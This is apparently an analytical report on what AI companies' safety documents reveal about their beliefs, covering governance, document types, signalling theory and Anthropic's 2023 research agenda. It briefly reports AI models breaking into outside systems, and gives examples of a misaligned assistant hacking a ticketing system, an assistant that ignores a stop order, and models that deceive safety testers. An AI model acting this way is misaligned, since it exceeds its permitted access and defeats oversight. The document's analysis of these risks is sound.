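# What AI Companies' Public Safety Statements Show About Their Beliefs on Risk

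## The companies, their safety documents and the dangers they name

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, all publish documents about the serious harm those systems could do. The documents range from essays by chief executives to the legal filings that a company must make before it sells shares to the public. Governments, journalists and investors often quote them as evidence of what the people closest to the technology believe. But the companies also sell AI, raise money on its prospects and answer to regulators, so a warning may reflect both belief and self-interest. The text alone rarely shows how much it reflects each, so it helps to know who owns and controls the company and what the company risks if a statement is false.

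### Ownership and control

Former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, even if doing so reduces near-term shareholder value.

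Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The public offering and a private sale alongside it valued the company at around $1.5 trillion and came to more than $107 billion, which WGCU describes as the largest share sale in history. The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price of $83.

Public shareholders have little say in how Anthropic is run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

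This arrangement shields Anthropic's leaders from shareholders, but the company still has to pay its bills. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Several of its suppliers are also shareholders. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus for stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, both in shares without a general vote. Google also has its own AI laboratory, which competes with Anthropic.

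OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the foundation appoints all of the group's directors and can replace them at any time. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

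OpenAI argues that the foundation's stake ties the foundation's interests to the company's long-term success. But the foundation is also supposed to restrain the company, and the stake gives it a large interest in the company's growth. The foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. The two boards also share most of their members. At the restructuring, every foundation director except Zico Kolter took a seat on the company's board. Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said that within a year a second director would also sit on the foundation's board but not the company's.

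OpenAI still raises its money privately. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to it, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports. By November OpenAI had postponed its own share listing and cut its target for a new funding round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft now have investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

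Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funds DeepMind's research from a much larger business in advertising, cloud computing and consumer products. DeepMind has no shares of its own to sell, so its researchers do not need to win over outside investors. But anything they publish about the dangers of AI also reflects on Google's products.

Outsiders know more about who approves a model at these companies than about who approves a text. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of Novartis, Vas Narasimhan, and a former Trump White House official, Chris Liddell, according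 to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Google DeepMind has described a process closer to a review of research. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that an AGI Safety Council led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg analyses risks and recommends safety measures. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The AGI Safety Council works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. Two executives chair the second council, so the review is internal.

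### The kinds of document

**Leadership essays** give a company's or a chief executive's view of where AI is heading. Anthropic signed *Core views on AI safety* (2023) as a company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published essays under his own name, including *The Adolescence of Technology* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, both from 2026. OpenAI's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, also belongs in this category. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported it alongside a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The intended readers of these essays are the public, politicians and possible recruits. The essays consist largely of opinion and prediction, so penalising anyone for them would be difficult. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledged that it might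 be "biased by our work on AI development".

**Research agendas** are written by a company's scientists, mainly for other scientists. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Google DeepMind's agenda is an April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security*, which Dragan and colleagues introduced to general readers. Some research papers are written for lawmakers instead. *Frontier AI regulation*, which OpenAI published in July 2023, argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that developers will struggle to prevent misuse once a model is deployed. A company that abandons a research plan pays no fine, but other researchers can see whether the promised work appears and may think less of the company if it does not.

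**Safety frameworks** set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. The 2025 version applies both thresholds to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

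Company staff write the frameworks, and governments were among the first intended readers. OpenAI (2023) described its plans for a framework in an October update for the UK AI Safety Summit. It published the framework that December, according to *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025). The commitments were voluntary at the time, and no AI regulator could fine a company for breaking them.

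Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models.

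OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as an explanation of how its practices fit these legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone who quotes an OpenAI commitment has to check which one it comes from.

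**System cards** are the safety reports that companies issue with new models. The staff who trained and tested the model write them for customers, outside researchers and regulators. Outsiders can check some of the claims by testing the released model, but they cannot repeat tests that the company ran on earlier internal versions. California's rule on false statements also covers these reports.

**Incident reports** describe cases in which a system has caused harm or got past its developer's limits. OpenAI published one in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI first disclosed the breach, Anthropic said that its own models had entered real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Security and safety staff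 usually prepare such reports for the affected organisations, customers and regulators. The victim of a break-in has its own records and can contradict a false account, even if no regulator gets involved.

**Securities filings** carry the heaviest legal consequences. Executives, lawyers and bankers draft them for investors, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if a prospectus misstates or omits a material fact. Liability for omissions gives lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's prospectus contains nearly 100 pages of risk factors, which tell investors what could harm the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

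Securities law also limits what a company may say outside the filing. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in June in a few sentences of regulated wording that gave no price or number of shares. In October it declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions, citing the quiet-period rules that apply during a share sale. A company's silence during such a period is therefore weak evidence of what it believes about risk.

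The main documents from March 2023 to November 2026, leaving aside the system cards that come with each major model, are:

| Date | Company | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | *Core views on AI safety* | Leadership essay and research agenda |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Announcement of the Superalignment team | Research agenda |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI | *Frontier AI regulation* | Research paper for lawmakers |
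| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, first version | Safety framework |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI | *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* | Update for the UK summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, first version | Safety framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first version | Safety framework |
| 2 April 2025 | Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security* | Research agenda |
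| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, second version | Safety framework |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, third version | Safety framework |
| January 2026 | Anthropic (Amodei) | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Leadership essay |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Safety framework for legal compliance |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic | Notice of a confidential draft prospectus | Securities notice |
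| July 2026 | Anthropic | Disclosure that its models had entered outside systems | Incident report |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* | Incident report |
| September 2026 | Anthropic (Amodei) | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Leadership essay |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Public prospectus | Securities filing |
| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | *Managing frontier AI risk* | Account of safety practices |
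| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Call for limits on superintelligence | Leadership essay |

### The dangers

The companies do not all categorize the dangers of AI in the same way, and a term can have a broader meaning in one document than in another. Five terms recur often enough to need a fixed definition.

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write messages in the style of a victim's bank. Anthropic's prospectus gives the more serious examples of cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

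*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues or does something that its developer did not intend. Dragan and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a system that pursues a goal different from the one people intended. In their example, someone asks an assistant to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper defines *mistakes* as harms that an AI system causes without knowing it. For example, a cooking assistant might suggest a peanut sauce for a dinner because nobody mentioned that a guest is allergic. Dragan and colleagues call this category "accidents" in their shorter account. In 2023, Anthropic made a similar distinction between systems that "strategically pursue dangerous goals" and systems that make "more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations".

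*Structural risks* arise from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, without any one of them being at fault. If every navigation app sends its drivers down the same side street to avoid a traffic jam, the side street jams too, even though each app gave sensible advice. On a larger scale, Anthropic worried in 2023 that rapid progress in AI would disrupt employment and the balance of power within and between countries.

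*Loss of control* means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably monitor, correct or stop it. A small example is an email assistant that keeps sending messages after its owner has told it to stop. The term describes the outcome, whatever the cause. A misaligned system could cause it, but so could an organisation that gradually hands over decisions until none of its staff know how to take them back. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, along with harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

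## What a public warning can show about what a company believes

### Whose belief is at issue

A sentence such as "the company believes AI could be catastrophic" can mean four things. The people named as a document's authors may believe it. The company's safety staff may believe it, including those who have published nothing. The chief executive, who has a large say in when a model is released, may believe it. Or the board may have accepted the claim as a basis for the company's decisions, whatever the directors think privately.

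Different documents are evidence about different people. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety is good evidence of what its authors think, but weaker evidence of what Alphabet's directors think. Amodei signs his essays, so they are evidence about someone with the power to act on his views. A prospectus is closer to a statement by the board, because officers and directors sign it, as State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out. But lawyers help write it, so it is better evidence of what the board will answer for in court than of what any director fears.

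Employees sometimes give stronger public warnings than their employer does. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned over the dangers of AI. Anthropic issued no response, according to State of AI. Hubinger's posts are strong evidence of what he believes, but not of whether the board shares his view.

These people also have different things to gain. In April 2023, Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's essay *Core views on AI safety*, that the essay never discussed the incentives of founders, funders, employees, former employees or the organisation itself. He expected all of them to face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Anthropic briefly admitted that it might be biased, but did not explain who would profit from what. A safety researcher may gain staff and standing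 when a company takes a danger seriously, while a sales director may lose a product launch. A warning from the sales director is therefore better evidence of belief than the same warning from the researcher.

### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating a belief on new evidence. In its simplest form, it uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

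*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are a reader's odds, before seeing the statement, that the company holds the belief, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the company would make the statement if it held the belief, divided by the probability that it would make the statement if it did not. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" when it is equally probable whatever the truth is. A neutral signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the reader's odds.

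Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders believe their technology could cause a catastrophe. The prior odds are then 1. All the probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| What the company does | Probability if its leaders hold the belief | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning that costs it nothing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
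| Takes a costly step, such as delaying a product | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | about 89% |
| Stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Publishes a warning that the law compels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The free warning raises the reader's confidence that the company holds the belief only from 50% to 60%, because a company without the belief would probably have published it too. The costly step is much stronger evidence because a company without the belief would almost never take it, even though most companies with the belief would not either.

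For the same reason, the absence of a costly step is fairly weak evidence of disbelief. On these numbers, leaders who hold the belief skip the step 60% of the time, and leaders who do not hold it skip the step 95% of the time. A reader who was 50% confident that the leaders hold the belief should drop to about 39% after seeing no costly step.

The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who begins at 10% should reach only about 14% after the free warning and 47% after the costly step. Two people who agree on how informative a company's conduct is can therefore still disagree about what the company believes.

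Repeated warnings from one company are easy to overrate because they aren't entirely separate pieces of evidence. A second warning that requires no sacrifice from the company would raise the estimate from 60% to 69% if it were independent of the first, but it adds almost nothing if the same communications strategy produced both.

The 50% in the last row applies only to the fact that the company published something. A law may require a company to publish a safety framework but let it choose which dangers to include, and those choices can still be evidence of what the company believes.

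Nobody can look up the probabilities, but three models from economics help estimate them by showing how a speaker's incentives affect what a listener can learn.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a claim that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to act on what the sender reports. Here, the sender could be an AI company that knows how dangerous its technology is, and the receiver could be a government deciding how strongly to respond.

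In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, the danger, *m*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The government chooses a response, *y*, on the same scale. It wants the response to match the danger, so its payoff is −(*y* − *m*)². The company wants a response stronger by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, so its payoff is −(*y* − *m* − *b*)². Both sides know the size of the bias.

The company cannot convey the exact danger under these conditions. If the government took every report literally, a company with a bias of 0.1 that knew the danger to be 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the response it wanted. The government would expect this and stop taking reports literally. The company can credibly report only which of several bands the danger falls into, and the government responds with the midpoint of that band.

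Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, works out how many bands are possible. A company whose danger lies exactly on the border between two bands must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. Otherwise it would misreport, and so would companies just beside it. This condition makes each band wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest band has width *a*₁ and there are *N* bands, their widths must add up to the whole scale:

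*N a*₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

The lowest band must have some width, so *a*₁ is greater than 0. That leaves the condition:

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a bias of 0.1, two bands give 0.4, which satisfies the condition, but three give 1.2, which does not. The company can therefore send only two distinguishable messages. The first means that the danger is between 0 and 0.3, and the second means that it is between 0.3 and 1. The government responds to the first with 0.15 and to the second with 0.65. A company at the border of 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both.

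A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages. At a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one message, and the government learns nothing. With a bias of 0.1, two messages cut the government's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

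The bands are also uneven. When the company wants a stronger response than the government does, "the danger is low" is a more precise message than "the danger is high." If the company wanted a weaker response, the pattern would reverse. So a reader needs to know whether alarm helps or hurts a company before giving it credit for an alarming statement.

Research on stock analysts raises the same issue. As Jiang summarises it, Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied investors who do not know whether an analyst's interests match their own. In their model, an analyst can credibly convey bad news but not good news. AI companies' warnings count as credible bad news of this kind only if the companies would prefer the public to be calm, and several critics say that they would not.

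Cheap talk can also convey no information. In *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) notes that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore the speaker and the speaker therefore has no reason to choose words carefully. But he also gives an example in which comparisons are informative even though simple praise is not. A seller who earns the same commission on either of two goods would persuade nobody by calling both excellent, but can credibly say which is better because the seller does not care which one the buyer takes. Making this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

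By the same logic, readers can learn more from a company's ranking of dangers than from its general level of alarm, but only if the company has no stake in the order. A company that sells security software, for instance, might have a reason to rank cyberattacks first. Wolitzky also questions how robust such results are, since even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

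### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can learn about applicants whose abilities they cannot observe. In his example, workers in one group each produce 1 unit of value and workers in another each produce 2. Education does not affect their productivity, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2, counting effort as well as money.

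Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with an education level of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not get that education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2, and employers can then tell the groups apart by their education.

Education works as a signal only if it requires a greater sacrifice from one group than from the other. If the sacrifice were the same for both, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. Likewise, a sacrifice by an AI company is informative only if it is smaller, all things considered, for a company that holds the belief.

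For example, suppose that delaying a model costs a company $100 million in sales and earns it $60 million worth of goodwill. A company that expects the model to do no harm loses $40 million by delaying. A company that expects the delay to save it $70 million in damage comes out $30 million ahead. Only the worried company delays, so the delay reveals its belief. But if the goodwill were worth $120 million, both companies would delay, and an observer could no longer tell which one was worried. (These figures are invented too.)

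*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that in a pooling equilibrium, every type of sender sends the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Safety frameworks could become this kind of signal. The first company to publish one may have revealed something about itself. Once customers and governments expect a framework from every large developer, they can learn much less from whether a company has one, although the contents can still differ.

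Costly acts can also have other causes. Spence allows that people may enjoy education or want the status it brings. A company may delay a model because it hasn't finished the model or lacks the computing power to serve customers. A reader has to ask whether the company would have delayed anyway before treating the delay as a signal of its beliefs about risk.

Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so only the cost of their signal makes it credible. AI companies publish year after year. If outsiders can later compare a company's statements with its conduct, even a statement that costs nothing to make puts some of its reputation at risk. A dated, specific promise is therefore better evidence than a general expression of concern.

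### When silence is informative

Both models so far concern what a company says or does. Two papers from 1981 explain what a listener can learn when a speaker leaves out facts.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing or give only a minimum. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Without a label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller expects this reasoning and so discloses the true number.

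Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. Anyone who reads only the summary of a long safety report is in the same position as these buyers.

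The argument works only if the speaker has the information and listeners know that. Listeners must also be able to check what the speaker discloses and notice what is missing, and disclosure must involve little expense, effort or risk. These conditions roughly hold if a company ran a standard test on a released model and left out the score, so readers can reasonably suspect that the score was bad. They do not hold for a company's private view of the chance of human extinction, because no one can check such a view and lawyers may have told executives to keep quiet about it.

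Much of what AI companies publish, including system cards and incident reports, could be falsified, but outsiders can check some of the claims. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this kind of communication, in which a speaker can misreport but faces a downside for doing so.

### Four explanations of a published warning

Commentators have offered four main explanations for why a company would warn the public about its own product. Each leads to different expectations about where warnings appear and what the company does next:

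| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The danger affects budgets and release decisions as well as public texts | Warnings stop once they become expensive |
| Marketing | Warnings accompany product launches and dwell on impressive powers more than on ordinary errors | The company keeps warning when it loses customers or investors by doing so |
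| Influence over regulation | Warnings address lawmakers and support rules that rivals would find harder to meet | The company supports rules that burden it more than its rivals |
| Protection against liability | Long, unranked lists of dangers in documents that investors can sue over, and few warnings elsewhere | The company volunteers frank warnings that no law requires |

In issue 407 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark takes companies' warnings to be sincere. Writing about Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, he commended the company for being honest about the problem of misalignment. Clark co-founded Anthropic and benefits if people trust the industry's warnings, although here he was praising a competitor.

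Matuschak doubted that good intentions would be enough. He argued that founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from moving faster, so any claim that Anthropic would resist that incentive needed much more justification. But his objection is more about what Anthropic will do than what it believes, since people can honestly fear an outcome and still fail to give up much to prevent it.

The marketing explanation has two versions. In one, a warning advertises the product's power by implying that a system capable of threatening humanity can also handle routine office work. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make an argument of this kind in *The AI Con* (2025), treating predictions of doom and abundance as two forms of the same hype. In the other version, the warning advertises the company. State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has set Anthropic apart from its competitors as the safety-conscious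 laboratory.

Clark finds the marketing explanation hard to believe. He noted with some exasperation that "some people even think it's a form of galaxy brained marketing", meaning a scheme too clever to be plausible. To show how odd the situation is, he imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people, and calling this a long-term research challenge. A customer who then turned to Chrysler would learn that its trucks had started to speed when they thought nobody was watching. No ordinary manufacturer would expect such announcements to sell cars.

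Clark's comparison has a weakness. A dangerous car threatens the person who buys it, so a warning gives that person a reason to buy a different one. A global catastrophe caused by an AI system would harm people who had never paid for it as much as its customers. A business that refused to subscribe would be no safer, so the warning might not deter it. But the comparison does count against the second version of the marketing explanation, because neither Ford nor Chrysler would stand out if both issued the same warning.

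After the resignation that Hubinger commented on in September 2026, some sceptics suggested that the episode was staged to promote Anthropic's coming share sale. State of AI replied that no bank running such a sale would want a headline about Anthropic's head of alignment science saying the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. This is a good reason to think the posts were not a stunt, but it does not apply to an essay from 2023, when Anthropic had no public share sale to protect.

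Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, gave the regulatory explanation in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023. He said that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that lobbyists were using this fear to argue for damaging laws. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to shape regulation to its own advantage. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's AI law. The exemption covers developers with annual revenue below $500 million, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic backed the law to harm start-ups.

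A company that believes AI could cause a catastrophe will usually want laws to prevent one, but so will a company that wants to hold back its rivals. Lobbying for regulation therefore doesn't by itself show whether a company is sincere or self-interested. More useful evidence is whether the company also supports rules that would slow its own work, and whether it still supports them when they are close to passing.

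The liability explanation fits securities filings best, since investors can sue over omissions. State of AI expected Anthropic's lawyers to describe catastrophe in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational harm and legal claims. But the explanation fits essays and interviews poorly. A frank warning there gives future plaintiffs something to quote, so a company that cared only about lawsuits would probably not publish it.

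A company may publish a single warning for several reasons. A researcher may draft it out of conviction, a communications team may approve it because it makes the product look good, and a policy team may send it to a legislator. The researcher is then sincere, but the company might have published the warning even if its leaders felt no concern.

### Safetywashing and voluntary promises

Critics use "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for work that a company presents as progress on safety although it does little to make AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general abilities, so a developer could report better safety results just because it had built a more capable model. Spending on "safety" raises the same problem, since some of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. Such spending would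 appeal even to a company with no particular fear of catastrophe, so it is weaker evidence of that fear than its size suggests.

Promises allow a more direct test, because outsiders can look for signs that a company has kept them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, with no penalties for breaking them. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

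The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues used only information the companies had published, and gave a zero when they found too little evidence. The companies had never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. A company might also keep quiet about how it guards its model weights because the details would help thieves. Grossman's argument does not apply when disclosure would harm the company in this way, so silence is weak evidence of neglect. Some of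 the companies also hardly develop models of their own and had few weights to protect.

A high score shows that a company published evidence of doing what it had promised, but the company may have promised only what it already planned to do. A kept promise may therefore be weak evidence of what the company believes, unless we know whether the promise changed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that the public can judge this.

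### Five questions for each danger

The cases that follow differ in their audiences and legal settings, but the same five questions apply to every danger in them:

1. **Does the company name the danger?** Naming a danger is usually free, so it is weak evidence of belief. Leaving one out can be more informative if the company included it before.
2. **Does the company rank the danger against others?** A ranking can be informative even when the speaker is biased, provided that the company has no stake in the order.
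3. **Does the danger trigger a capability threshold?** A threshold is a commitment, and outsiders can later check whether the company kept to it or moved it.
4. **Does the danger receive resources?** Staff, money and computing power have other uses, so assigning them to a danger has a cost. The evidence is stronger when the work does not also improve a product.
5. **Has the company given something up over the danger?** A delayed release or a lost contract is the strongest evidence of the five, if the company would not have accepted the loss for some other reason.

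## Anthropic's essays on risk, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first long account of the dangers of AI in March 2023, soon after it began deploying Claude. Amodei published his latest essay on the subject in November 2026, after the company's shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq. The same few dangers appear throughout, but their order, the space given to each and the proposed remedies change. Some changes followed new evidence about AI systems, while others suited a new audience or Anthropic's business.

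### The forecast behind the 2023 essay

*Core views on AI safety* starts by forecasting AI progress, since most of the dangers it describes depend on AI becoming far more capable than it was in 2023. Anthropic reasons that AI systems improve when developers use more training data, more computing power or better algorithms. In the mid-2010s, some of Anthropic's future staff noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter and that the computing power used for the largest systems was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably as models grow and train on more data.

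At that point, difficulties with logical reasoning, long-term memory or other abilities might still have stopped progress. By 2023, Anthropic judged that AI had overcome some of these difficulties, including those with logical reasoning. Training a leading model also cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to keep scaling up, and AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic concluded that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade.

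The forecast depends on a trend continuing, and Anthropic accepted that it might not. The company thought the forecast was more likely right than wrong, and argued that even a plausible chance of such rapid change was worth preparing for. But the forecast also appeals to investors, who have little reason to fund a technology that is about to stall, so Anthropic would probably have published it whether or not it was worried about safety.

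Two dangers follow from the forecast. One is that developers may fail to align systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic compared these developers to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If such a system pursued goals that conflicted with people's interests, the consequences could be "dire". The other danger is that rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power, and companies or countries might race to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust. Anthropic expected the dangers to compound, since disruption would make it harder to build AI carefully.

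### Three scenarios and a research portfolio

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. It described three scenarios and gave itself a different job in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains it on a written set of principles. The main dangers would be toxic output, deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic's safety work would matter less, and it might move some effort to helping policymakers with structural risks.

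In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers, find safer ways to train AI and spread those methods to other developers. It expected its research to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work and "sound the alarm". If the problem were only nearly hopeless, the world might instead halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

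It may be hard to tell which scenario is real, because a model that passes very demanding safety tests could be safe or could have learned to deceive its testers. Anthropic therefore promised to act as if the pessimistic scenario were possible until it had sufficient evidence against it. It named the failure of safety techniques as a key indicator, but did not say how much failure would be enough. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise.

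The company spread its research across six areas so that some of it would be useful in any scenario:

- **Mechanistic interpretability** tries to reverse-engineer a trained model into steps that people can understand. Anthropic called it a "big, risky bet" and hoped that it would expose models that only pretend to be safe.
- **Scalable oversight** uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, because people may be unable to check enough of a model's work or may be fooled by it.
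- **Process-oriented learning** rewards a model for taking sound steps that people can follow, instead of for reaching a result by any means.
- **Research on generalization** traces a model's outputs to its training data. It could show whether an alarming answer merely repeats a text or reflects a lasting tendency.
- **Testing for dangerous failure modes** involves deliberately training traits such as deception into models too weak to do serious harm.
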